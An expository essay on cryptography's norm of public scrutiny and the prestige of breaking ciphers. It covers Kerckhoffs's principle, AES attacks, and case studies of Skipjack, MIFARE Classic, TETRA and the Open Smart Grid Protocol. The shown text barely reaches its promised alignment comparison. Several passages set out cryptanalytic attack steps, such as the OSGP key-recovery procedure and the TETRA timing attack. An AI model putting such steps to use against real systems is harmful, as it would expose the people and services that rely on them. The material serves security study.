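# The prestige of breaking schemes and the norm of public scrutiny in cryptography, and whether alignment research has an equivalent

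## Schemes, attacks and breaks

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep information secret or authentic when someone tries to read or tamper with it. Cryptanalysis is the study of attacks on those methods. Academic cryptographers do both in the open. A designer publishes a method in full, outsiders try to break it, and the field gives prizes and jobs to people who succeed. Much of the trust in a published cipher comes from this public scrutiny by outsiders who were able to attack it and had a reason to try.

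Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A proposal in this field is a method that somebody claims will make an AI system safer or better understood. Cryptographers define failure unusually precisely, which makes their field a useful comparison when asking whether alignment research rewards people who show that a proposal fails.

### Schemes and security claims

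A scheme is a specified cryptographic method with a stated security claim. Examples include ciphers, digital signatures (which show who wrote a message) and hash functions (which condense a message into a short fingerprint). A cipher uses a key, a short string of bits that the sender and receiver keep secret, to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext). The adversary is anyone who wants to defeat the scheme. Cryptographers assume that the adversary knows everything about the scheme except the key, an assumption called Kerckhoffs's principle.

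*Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies the cipher that now protects much of the world's data. AES encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits (16 bytes), passing each block through a series of near-identical rounds. A round replaces every byte using a fixed lookup table (the S-box), moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with material from the key. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds.

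An adversary who has a few plaintexts and their ciphertexts can try every key until one fits, whatever the cipher's design. Stevens (2017), in the lecture notes *Selected Areas in Cryptology*, calls attacks that work on every scheme of a given type "generic". These attacks limit how secure any such scheme can be. For AES-128 the limit is 2^128 trial encryptions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the security claim is, roughly, that nobody can recover the key with less work. Cryptographers state the amount of work as a power of two, so lowering the exponent by one halves it.

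In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2020) calculated that all the Bitcoin miners at the time, working together, would need 2^38 (some 275 billion) years to perform about 2^128 operations.

A security claim is a claim that an adversary cannot do a particular thing within a stated limit on resources. An attack is a procedure for doing that thing, whatever resources it needs. A break is an attack that stays within the limit and so falsifies the claim, even if it is impractical to run.

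### What the attacker may see

A claim of this kind means little unless it specifies what the adversary has to work with. In a ciphertext-only attack, the adversary has nothing but intercepted encrypted traffic. In a known-plaintext attack, the adversary also has some messages together with their encryptions, but did not choose them. Allied codebreakers at Bletchley Park used such pairs, which they called cribs, against the German Enigma machine. A chosen-plaintext attack lets the adversary submit any message and receive its encryption, and a chosen-ciphertext attack lets the adversary submit ciphertexts and receive their decryptions. Cryptographers model these last two attacks with an oracle, an imaginary black box that holds the secret key and answers queries.

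Few real eavesdroppers have a black box that decrypts ciphertexts of their choice, and Aumasson concedes that the chosen-ciphertext model rarely captures reality. Cryptographers assume this access deliberately, because a cipher that is safe against an adversary with that much access is at least as safe against one with less. An attack, however, is more worrying the less access it needs. Some published attacks on AES work only in the related-key model, where the adversary also sees data encrypted under other keys that have a chosen mathematical relation to the secret one. Practitioners have mostly disregarded those attacks.

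### Grades of break

Academic cryptographers use "broken" far more loosely than most people, who take it to mean that someone can read their messages. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Schneier defines a break as any weakness an attacker can exploit with less work than brute force. An attack that takes 2^110 encryptions therefore breaks a cipher with 2^128 keys, even if it needs wildly impractical amounts of chosen plaintext or storage. He calls the minimum needed for a break a "certificational weakness", meaning evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised.

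The mildest result is a distinguisher. Give an algorithm A a black box that contains either the cipher, under a random key, or a permutation of the blocks picked purely at random, and let A output 1 or 0. In Stevens's definition the cipher is indistinguishable from random if, for every A within set limits on queries and computation,

|Pr[A(cipher) = 1] − Pr[A(random) = 1]| ≤ ε

for some tiny ε. A distinguisher is an algorithm that exceeds this bound. It need not reveal a key or a single word of a message. Aumasson imagines one for AES that makes 2^100 queries and then guesses right 50.1% of the time, and he reckons that academic cryptographers would agree that AES was broken. The standard is so strict for a reason. Anyone who can recover the key can also tell the cipher from random, by checking the recovered key against the box's answers, so a cipher with no distinguisher has no key recovery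 attack either.

A cryptanalyst who cannot break the full cipher can attack a version with fewer rounds. Schneier says most breaks begin this way, and some reach the full cipher years later. Aumasson is less charitable and regards reduced-round attacks as negative results presented as positive ones, since the cryptanalysts failed to break the scheme but got one round further than last time. He still wants them published because they show that capable people spent time on the design and got no further.

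By 2000, cryptanalysts could attack seven of AES-128's ten rounds, and progress since then has mostly meant lowering the complexity of the seven-round attack. A 2013 attack brought it to 2^99. In 2026 Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, cut it to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts, with 2^105 chosen plaintexts. That is far too much to run, so they ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and checked the components of the real one separately. They credit a language model with finding the improvement autonomously. A commentary, *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), describes more human steering than this suggests, with researchers rejecting easier targets and pushing the model back to seven rounds. It says that "AES remains fine" and puts the bill for AI usage at about $100,000.

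An attack on the full scheme that beats exhaustive search is a break in the strict sense, even if nobody could carry it out. Stevens gives two reasons to care about such impractical attacks. First, they disprove the designers' claim by exposing a structural weakness, which may later lead to a practical attack. Second, an early warning is useful because replacing a deployed scheme usually takes more than a few years.

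Only practical attacks hurt users directly. The Flame malware, for instance, exploited a collision in the hash function MD5, meaning two different inputs that produce the same output. Such attacks on modern ciphers and hash functions are rare, and Aumasson writes that attackers have "almost never" compromised an information system through cryptanalysis of a modern design.

### A worked example: the biclique attack on AES-128

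The best attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 is a break on paper but far from a practical one. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, recover the key with about 2^126.1 operations, using chosen ciphertexts but no related keys.

The attack still goes through every possible key. What it does is make each test cheaper:

1. Divide the 2^128 keys into 2^112 groups of 2^16, and arrange each group as a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns.
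2. For each group, construct 256 ciphertexts and 256 intermediate states of the cipher, such that the key in row i and column j links state j to ciphertext i across the last three rounds. This structure, in which every state connects to every ciphertext, is the biclique. It takes few computations to build, because changes along the rows and changes along the columns do not interfere with each other over those three rounds.
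3. Ask the oracle to decrypt the 256 ciphertexts.
4. If the secret key is in the group, it must also link one of the resulting plaintexts to the matching state across the first seven rounds. Test this by computing forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the state, and comparing a single byte in the middle. Most of the computation is the same from one key to the next, so store it once and redo only the parts that differ.

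The saving comes from that last step. A full AES-128 encryption, including the work of expanding the key, uses the equivalent of 200 S-box lookups. Testing one more key in a group takes 55. Each test therefore costs 55/200 of an encryption, or about 0.28, and a group of 2^16 keys costs about 2^14.14 encryptions. With small overheads, Bogdanov and colleagues arrive at a total of

2^112 × (2^8 + 2^14.14 + 2^8) ≈ 2^126.18.

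Dividing 2^128 by 2^126.18 gives a speed-up of about 3.5. The longer-key versions of AES fare much the same:

| Version | Rounds | Exhaustive search | Biclique attack | Speed-up | Chosen ciphertexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 2^128 | 2^126.18 | 3.5 | 2^88 |
| AES-192 | 12 | 2^192 | 2^189.74 | 4.8 | 2^80 |
| AES-256 | 14 | 2^256 | 2^254.42 | 3.0 | 2^40 |

This attack poses no danger to users of AES-128. On the Bitcoin yardstick, a 3.5-fold speed-up cuts the time needed from 275 billion years to about 78 billion. The attacker would also need the key holder to decrypt 2^88 blocks (roughly 3 × 10^26) of the attacker's choosing. Bogdanov and colleagues joked on their title slide at a conference that August that AES-128 might need renaming to AES-126, but the paper's abstract says that the attacks "do not threaten the practical use of AES in any way".

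It may not count as a break even on paper. Aumasson holds that the attack effectively takes more resources than plain brute force. The 2^126.18 figure counts S-box work and leaves out the work of obtaining 2^88 decryptions. Bogdanov and colleagues anticipated complaints about so thin a margin and replied that their count is precise, that a faster implementation of AES would very likely speed up their attack along with brute force, and that they knew of no generic method that gains anything from having part of the cipher's input-output table. The field usually lists computation, data and memory separately, and by that convention they have the stronger case, since the computation figure is lower than 2^128 by a factor of 3.5, which makes the claim false. Someone pricing actual hardware could reasonably side with Aumasson.

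The Register's *AES crypto broken by 'groundbreaking' attack* (2011) drew so many angry letters about its headline that the editors added a note defending "broken" as the correct technical term. In the same article, Nate Lawson, a cryptographer who was not involved in the work, said that recovering a key would still take trillions of years and that there was no better cipher to switch to. NIST's 2023 update of the AES standard made editorial changes but no technical changes to the algorithm. As of 2026, Nasr and Carlini still list bicliques as the best attack on the full cipher in the ordinary single-key setting.

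### What a security proof does

Attacks still matter for schemes that come with a proof of security, because nearly all such proofs are reductions, which rest on assumptions. The prover shows how to convert any adversary who defeats the scheme into an algorithm that solves some other problem with not much more computation. If that problem is hard, the scheme is secure. The step above from key recovery to a distinguisher is a simple example of a reduction. The proof still assumes that the underlying problem is hard and that real attackers have only the access specified in the model. Hardness assumptions do fail. Aumasson mentions a family of elliptic curves whose estimated security fell from 128 bits to 59. The one-time pad needs no hardness assumption, but its key must be random, as long as the message, and never used twice. AES has no reduction to a well-studied hard problem. Its designers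 could show strong resistance to differential cryptanalysis, one important family of attacks. For other attacks, users rely on the fact that people have kept trying to break AES and have not succeeded.

### Where attacks appear

Many of those people publish through the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a non-profit scientific body founded in 1982. Its three main annual conferences are Crypto, held in Santa Barbara, California, and Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt, which move from city to city. It also publishes the *Journal of Cryptology* and runs smaller meetings on particular areas, such as Fast Software Encryption. New designs and attack papers (papers whose main result is an attack or a better method of attack) appear in the same venues.

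The IACR also hosts the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where authors post preprints that anyone can read. The biclique paper appeared there on 17 August 2011, the day after its authors' talk at Crypto. They posted a revision two weeks later, and the peer-reviewed version was published at Asiacrypt that year.

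## What Kerckhoffs's principle requires and what it does not

Outsiders can attack AES because NIST published every detail of it. Cryptographers usually defend that openness by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, but the principle concerns only what a designer should assume about the enemy. It does not require the owner to publish the design, or imply that a published design deserves more trust than a secret one. The slogan "no security through obscurity" blurs these claims. A computer security researcher who accepts some of the blame for spreading the slogan around 1990 writes in CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* that it "arguably" goes back to Kerckhoffs. Kerckhoffs's own claims are narrower than the slogan in some ways and bolder in others.

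### Kerckhoffs's six requirements

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) he complained that French professors were recommending ciphers which a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve within an hour. He tells of a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key and asked a staff officer to try without it. The officer had the text within a few hours. (Luckily, he was the minister's son.)

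Kerckhoffs thought that many ingenious methods would do for a few people exchanging letters for a while. An army needs a system that many commanders can use for an unlimited time, and they cannot change their arrangements whenever they like. For that case he set six requirements:

1. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.
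3. Correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The second requirement is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean secrecy of the material part of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, and he expressly excluded the key. His argument was logistical. An army can safely give a cipher that depends on a secret codebook only to its most senior commanders, because if more people carry the codebook, every skirmish may compromise it, even without treachery. The French army was using a code dictionary at the time, and Kerckhoffs would have scrapped it for this reason alone.

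Kerckhoffs applied the rule even to a cipher he thought strong, the grille, which is a metal plate with holes. The sender writes letters through the holes, gives the plate a quarter turn and repeats this until the letters fill a square. An Austrian colonel, Fleissner, had improved the device, and the new version seemed indecipherable to Kerckhoffs. He still rejected it for use in war because it absolutely required secrecy.

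Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who quote the principle often forget the clause in the third requirement about changing the key. A device with a key burned into it at the factory may have an entirely public design, but an owner who loses that key has to replace the device, which is the kind of trouble Kerckhoffs wanted to avoid.

### Shannon's and Bellovin's versions

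Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, needed the same assumption for his mathematical analysis of secrecy. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T_i, one for each key i, with a probability p_i that the sender chooses that key. Encrypting a message M with key i produces the cryptogram E = T_i M. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family of transformations and all the probabilities, but not which key the sender chose.

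Shannon expected readers to object that real codebreakers often do not know what cipher they are facing. He answered by treating the type of cipher as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell whether a message went through a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher (which switches between alphabets from letter to letter), then the key includes which of the three was used.

His own formula shows that hiding which of several known designs is in use adds little protection. The enemy needs to intercept roughly H(K)/D letters before only one solution remains, where H(K) is the uncertainty about the key in decimal digits and D is the redundancy of English, about 0.7 digits per letter. Three equally likely types of cipher add log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 digits to H(K), so the enemy needs only about 0.48/0.7 ≈ 0.7 more letters, though finding the solution may take more work.

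The calculation works only if the enemy can list the candidates. Shannon conceded that nobody can assign a probability to an entirely new system without discovering it first. For that case he relied on the prediction that the enemy will eventually find the system out. He wrote that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run.

Kerckhoffs accepted that no system could be mathematically indecipherable under his conditions. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy is possible against an enemy who knows the system, but only with at least as many keys as possible messages. No officer could memorise a key of that size, so perfect secrecy conflicts with Kerckhoffs's third requirement.

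Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, gave a more relaxed version in 2009, which the Citizendium article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes. He advised designers to assume that their opponents know the system in detail. A former official at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that the agency assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Once a design meets that standard, Bellovin saw nothing wrong with trying to keep it secret as one more hurdle, as long as nobody relies on the secrecy. For example, British codebreakers lost time on Enigma because they did not know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors, a fixed order that was not part of the key.

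### Why designing for exposure does not require publishing

The argument for assuming that the enemy knows the design runs roughly like this:

1. Many people have to hold some part of a widely used system. In 1883 they were officers and clerks, and today they include manufacturers, repairers and customers.
2. Sooner or later an adversary will get the design from one of them, by capture, theft or bribery, or by buying a device and taking it apart.
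3. The owner may not notice.
4. Changing a key is cheap. Changing a design means replacing every device or codebook in the field.
5. The owner should therefore make sure that an adversary who has the design, but not the key, still cannot read anything.

This argument is weaker when fewer people know the design. Two friends who write to each other for a month may well keep their method secret, and Kerckhoffs excluded such cases from the start.

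It does not follow from the argument that the owner should publish. An army can design a cipher to stay secure after capture and still keep the design secret. The case for publication also assumes that outsiders will find flaws the owner's experts missed, that the owner can repair them, and that the repairs are worth more than the help publication gives to attackers. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argued that hiding vulnerabilities makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely. They cited the history of cryptography, in which open analysis had repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the original designers had not thought of. The claim that outside reviewers find such weaknesses is empirical, and someone could accept the whole five-step argument and still doubt it.

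Kerckhoffs did want publication, but as a way to train users. He urged the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, that students could pass on to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. He argued that officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give away the keys of even the best ones. He came closer to the modern argument when he said that people misjudged the strength of their ciphers because of a lack of serious work on codebreaking.

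Publishing a design makes it more trustworthy only if competent people then examine it and make their findings public. If nobody has tried to attack a published cipher, the lack of known attacks is very weak evidence of its strength.

### A classified cipher that withstood exposure

The NSA designed the block cipher Skipjack to be secure even if an enemy had the algorithm, then classified it. Skipjack had an 80-bit key and was intended for the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device whose keys the US government could recover for wiretaps. In 1993, a small panel of outside cryptographers examined the cipher under security clearance and concluded that its strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, academic cryptanalysts soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, but the full cipher has not been broken.

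So a secret cipher can satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. The NSA could manage this because it employed professional codebreakers. According to Citizendium, a military organisation will generally not use a cipher until its own signals intelligence staff have approved it. Those staff need the full details, but the details can be kept secret from everyone else. Nobody else could check the 1993 verdict for five years, so customers had to trust a panel that could not show its working and was acting on behalf of a government that wanted access to their calls.

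The review of the cipher also did not protect the system around it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chips' encryption while defeating the wiretap mechanism, and he did not need to know Skipjack's design.

### MIFARE Classic

The MIFARE Classic was a contactless card that passengers used to pay for transport in London, the Netherlands and elsewhere. Its cipher, Crypto-1, had a 48-bit key, and the manufacturer had kept the design secret since the mid-1990s, even though millions of people carried a chip that contained it. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz showed how they had recovered much of the cipher from the chip by grinding it down layer by layer, photographing each layer under a microscope and identifying the logic gates.

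Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the complete Crypto-1 cipher and published it in 2008, after a court refused to stop them. The cipher stores its 48-bit state in a shift register, a row of bits that moves along one place at each step. The output function reads only every second bit, so an attacker can work on the odd and even bits separately and combine the results, which takes far less effort than searching all 48 bits together. With one or two recorded login attempts at a genuine card reader, the Nijmegen attack recovered the key in under a second on an ordinary computer.

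Unlike Skipjack, Crypto-1 did not remain secure once its design was known. It was weak from the start, and secrecy only delayed the discovery. If the design had been published, researchers would presumably have found the same attack in the 1990s, before transport operators had spent heavily on the cards.

### TETRA

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a European standard for two-way radio that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted in 1995. Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use it. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, secret. Manufacturers could see them only after signing a non-disclosure agreement and had to build protection against reverse engineering into their radios.

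Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted three of the four ciphers from a Motorola radio that anyone could buy. The radio stored the ciphers' secret code in a module encrypted with AES, inside a protected area of the chip. The researchers used an ordinary software bug to run their own programs on the radio. They then removed part of AES's S-box from fast memory, made the chip decrypt data thousands of times, and measured how long it took. Decryption ran slightly slower whenever it needed a missing entry. These delays revealed 48 of the 128 key bits, and a more elaborate version of the attack revealed the rest, all without breaking the AES algorithm itself.

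TEA1, the cipher for general commercial use, compresses its 80-bit key into a 32-bit register before encrypting. That leaves 2^32 possibilities, about 4.3 billion, instead of the 2^80 a customer would have expected, and a laptop could find the key in less than a minute. Meijer and colleagues called the weakening deliberate because anyone who read the algorithm would see it at once.

In Kim Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* (2023), Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA, declined to call the reduction of the key to 32 bits a backdoor and said that a full-strength key would not have passed export controls. ETSI had kept the ciphers secret on the "strong recommendation" of governments. Murgatroyd said he could "only assume" that 32 bits had been enough 25 years earlier. That is very hard to believe, because in 1998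 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days, and a 56-bit key has 16 million times as many possible values as a 32-bit key.

The export argument is more serious, but it justifies only using a short key, not concealing that the key is short. Alich, Askeland and colleagues observe in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that an openly declared 32-bit key would have satisfied the regulations just as well. Customers could then have decided whether to rely on it to run a pipeline. Publishing the algorithm would have made this kind of concealment impossible, even if no skilled cryptanalyst had studied it.

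Another of the flaws was in the part of the standard that ETSI had published. TETRA's ciphers turn the key and the current time into a stream of bits, the keystream, which the radio combines with the message. Using the same keystream for two messages reveals information about both. Radios take the time from unauthenticated base-station broadcasts, so an attacker with a fake base station can set a radio's clock back and make it repeat old keystream, whichever cipher it runs. Anyone could have spotted this without seeing the secret ciphers, yet nobody had reported it in more than two decades. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the closed ciphers discouraged researchers from studying TETRA at all. That seems plausible, but the case also shows that publishing a document does not guarantee that anyone will examine it.

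According to Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023), the researchers privately warned manufacturers and users for more than a year before announcing their findings on 24 July 2023 and releasing the code on 9 August. ETSI had already amended the standard. It first planned to keep its replacement ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, secret too, but in 2024 it published both the old and new ciphers.

Outsiders could then examine TEA3, which police and other emergency services outside Europe use. Its S-box sends two different inputs to the same output, which one cryptographer told Zetter "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor". He expected a published attack within a year. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers about the S-box, and they assured him that it was harmless. Alich and colleagues found a different weakness. The 80-bit register holding the key splits into two 40-bit registers, so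 it repeats after about 2^40 steps instead of a possible 2^80. This would allow a faster-than-generic attack on around three quarters of all keys if the time value fed to the cipher had at least 32 bits, but it has 29. They found no practical attack in this first public test, which is consistent with the government cryptographers' assurance.

Other ciphers in the two sets were weaker. TEA4 and TEA7 both have an effective key length of 56 bits, although ETSI introduced TEA7 in 2022 with a nominal key of 192 bits.

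ETSI's standing advice to users who needed more protection was to add end-to-end encryption, a further layer that only the sender and the recipient can remove. Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, reports that the same researchers examined one such product and found that it compresses a 128-bit key to 56 bits before encrypting. *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*, a news report on the work, says that special forces and intelligence teams are among the main users of this kind of encryption.

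### Secrecy as an extra layer

Keeping a design secret can still delay an attacker, as it did with Enigma's wiring, and for some messages a short delay is enough. A 1999 essay on Slashdot argues that orders that matter only for hours or days may not need a fully reviewed cipher. Its example is the Navajo code talkers, who passed American orders in the Pacific war in a slangy version of their own language.

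Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries made a version of this argument, claiming that three or four hours of protection was enough for wartime orders. He replied that some messages stay valuable for longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has solved one dispatch can also immediately read every later one in the same key. He was writing about weak ciphers, but his reply applies even more strongly to secret methods, because a method usually stays in use far longer than a key.

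Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, gave a more general account in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004). He asked how the cryptographers' slogan and the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships" could both be good advice. He argued that disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, and that the balance varies from case to case. For example, a pit covered with leaves works well against an attacker who has never seen it, and a signpost would ruin it. But the pit is much less useful if attackers can return repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell each other what they learned.

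Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights one factor, L, which is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Swire ranks such factors as high or low without numbers, so his model can sort cases but cannot settle close ones. He thinks secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, because people who do not know that someone is listening have little chance to learn how the listening works.

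On Swire's account, hiding the design of a cipher in a mass-market product, such as a card or radio, gains little. Anyone who owns the product can attack it at home, as often as they like and without the manufacturer noticing, and can post the results for everyone else. His account conflicts with the slogan over things like the placement of alarms or the configuration of one company's network, which attackers cannot buy and practise on.

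Some readers thought that Swire had conceded too much to the military view. Aitel (2004), who ran a security company, objected to his conclusion that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel wrote that you would know if someone stole your chair today, but might not know if someone had hacked you. The objection applies to secret designs, because an owner who counts secrecy as a layer of defence needs to know when it is lost, and copying a file leaves the original in place. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that Swire took "disclosure" to mean revealing every detail, which its supporters do not ask for. Cryptographers, for example, want the key kept secret.

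The extra layer of secrecy also prevents outside review. Meijer and colleagues argue that ETSI's restrictions hampered scientists more than criminals or spies, who care less about licence terms and can steal a specification or quietly extract it. An intelligence agency can replace some of the lost review with its own codebreakers. This is harder for a standards body that serves power companies, and its customers cannot check whether it has tried. Zetter suggested a compromise to Murgatroyd in which independent experts would examine the secret ciphers and be free to publish their findings once ETSI had fixed any problems. Murgatroyd saw nothing wrong with this, provided that the reviewers did not reveal the algorithms. Such a review would probably have exposed TEA1's 32-bit key, but outsiders still could not have checked the reviewers' work on the other ciphers.

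## Why designers cannot vouch for their own ciphers

Customers who buy a secret cipher have to take someone's word for its strength, usually the designer's. Cryptographers give that word little weight, even when the designer is honest and competent, because anyone can design a cipher that they themselves cannot break. Many people now call this maxim Schneier's law, though the idea is much older than Schneier.

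### From Babbage to "Schneier's law"

In 1864 Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers and broke ciphers for pleasure, mocked how everyone who knew a little about deciphering had a "strong conviction" that they could construct a cipher nobody else could solve. A century later, David Kahn's history of cryptography, *The Codebreakers*, made the same complaint about intelligent men who thought they could invent an unbreakable cipher "if they just tried". Schneier quotes both as forerunners in *Schneier's Law* (2011).

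Schneier's own wording comes from a memo to amateur cipher designers in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 1998), written when he was seeing about two new ciphers a week from amateurs. He told them that anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer", can easily create an algorithm that they cannot break themselves, and that the hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. Babbage and Kahn were describing vanity, but Schneier's point also applies to experts who are not vain.

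The name "Schneier's law" came from Cory Doctorow, a writer who then worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He used it in *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (2004), which tried to persuade Microsoft to give up on software locks that stop people copying music and films. His wording of the maxim covers all security systems, not just ciphers, and Schneier regards that generalisation as his own contribution. Doctorow concluded from the maxim that the only way to find a system's flaws is to disclose how it works and invite public feedback, and that laws against breaking copy locks prevent this. The NSA's Skipjack is a counterexample to his claim that disclosure is the only way.

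In 2006 Schneier turned the maxim into advice for responding to someone who hands you a system and says they believe it is secure. He suggested first asking "Who the hell are you?" and then saying "Show me what you've broken".

Three claims are mixed up in these quotations:

- **Overconfidence:** people overrate the ciphers they design.
- **Weak evidence:** a designer's failure to break a design says little about its strength.
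- **Credentials:** a designer who has broken other people's schemes deserves more trust.

In the 2011 post, Schneier said his point was that people offer their own failure to break their cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable, and that this evidence is weak. He then blurred the point by adding a psychology experiment on overconfidence, in which the people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Overconfidence may explain why beginners are so sure of themselves, but it cannot explain why even the best cryptographer's failure to find an attack is weak evidence, which is a matter of probability.

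### How much a failed attack is worth

Let p be the probability, before anyone tries to break a scheme, that it is sound, meaning that no attack falsifies its security claim. If the scheme is unsound, let m be the probability that an examiner misses the attack. A sound scheme always survives the examination, and an unsound one survives with probability m. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the scheme is sound, given that the examiner found nothing, is

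p / (p + (1 − p)m).

Put another way, finding nothing divides the odds that the scheme is unsound by 1/m. An examiner who misses 95% of existing attacks therefore hardly changes the odds at all. Suppose that one amateur cipher in twenty is sound and that its designer is an examiner of this kind. After the designer tries and fails to break it, the probability that it is sound goes from 5% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 5.2%.

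A better examiner makes a large difference, as does a better starting point:

| Chance of missing an existing attack (m) | Probability of soundness, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.2% | 51% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 10% | 34% | 91% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% |

These numbers are only illustrations, but we have good reason to think that m is high for designers in particular. Designers build a cipher to resist the attacks they know about. If they do this well, any remaining flaws are of kinds they do not know about, so looking longer will not help much. An equally able outsider who knows different attacks has a better chance of finding them.

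Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, devised an encryption scheme as a student in the early 1970s that he thought was brilliant. It added a stream of pseudorandom numbers to the message to defeat frequency analysis (breaking a cipher by counting how often each letter appears), and he believed no intelligence agency could crack it. Years later he found the same scheme in several introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in codebreaking. He tells this story in the PGP manual, which a reader quoted under Schneier's post.

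Zimmermann had defended against the attack he knew about. But an attacker who can guess part of a message can subtract it from the ciphertext to get part of the number stream. An ordinary random number generator is predictable enough that the attacker can then work out the rest.

### Repairing a cipher until the reviewer gives up

An outside review does not always solve the problem. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) describes a client with no training in cryptography who desperately wanted his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the firm broke it in two days. The firm also broke the third version, but the fourth survived the 40 hours that the contract paid for, and the client was satisfied.

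Schneier thought the client was in one way worse off than before. He had started with an obviously bad cipher and no analysis to show buyers. Now he had a cipher whose flaws were not obvious and documentation that professionals had failed to break it. Another competent cryptographer might look at it for a few days, find nothing and move on.

The formula helps explain what went wrong. Each repair removed a flaw that this firm could find quickly, so with every round the firm became more likely to miss whatever flaws were left. Three broken versions in a row were also good evidence that the client was bad at designing ciphers, which should have lowered the starting probability that the fourth was secure.

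According to the 1998 memo, a friend of Schneier's found a quicker way to end such a cycle. An amateur kept bringing him repaired versions of a broken cipher. The friend finally laid three envelopes on the table and said that each contained an attack. He told the amateur to take one and not to return until he had found the other two himself, and the amateur never came back.

Schneier thought that most good cryptographic systems had come out of the cycle. His example was IPsec, a set of protocols for securing internet traffic. A committee designed it in public while many people proposed, broke and modified parts of it. A consultant's 40 hours of review cannot replace that, although having many attackers helps less if they would all miss the same things.

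### The smart-grid digest

Bad home-made cryptography can also get into a published standard. The Open Smart Grid Protocol carries messages to and from electricity meters. ETSI, the body behind TETRA, adopted it as a standard in 2012, and by 2015 an estimated four million devices used it. To stop anyone forging or altering messages, the protocol attaches a short tag to each one. A function called the OMA digest computes the tag from the message and a 96-bit secret key.

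Jovanovic and Neves, in *Practical Cryptanalysis of the Open Smart Grid Protocol* (2015), showed how to recover that key almost for free. The digest holds eight bytes in memory and updates one of them for every byte of the message. At each update, a single key bit decides whether a byte rotates one place to the left or one place to the right. The simplest attack works like this:

1. Get the tag of any message, then the tag of a second message that differs from it only in the top bit of one byte.
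2. After eight updates, the difference has spread to the top bit of all eight bytes in memory. This happens every time, whatever the key.
3. The next update rotates the changed bit either round to the bottom of its byte or one place down from the top. Which of the two happens depends on the key bit, so comparing the bottom bits reveals it.
4. The updates are reversible. Use the key bits already found to wind both calculations back, and repeat for the next bit.

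This takes one query for each of the 96 key bits, plus one for the original message. Jovanovic and Neves could read off eight key bits at once by changing the message a few steps earlier, which cut the total to 13 queries. They needed only four queries with about 2^25 simple operations, which take a computer less than a second.

Another version of the attack would be easier to use against a real meter. The attacker needs one genuine encrypted message and a device that reveals whether it accepts an altered copy. Recovering the key takes an average of 168 altered copies, or 144 if the attacker can submit unencrypted messages. The protocol derives its encryption key from this 96-bit key, so the attacker can then read and forge any message.

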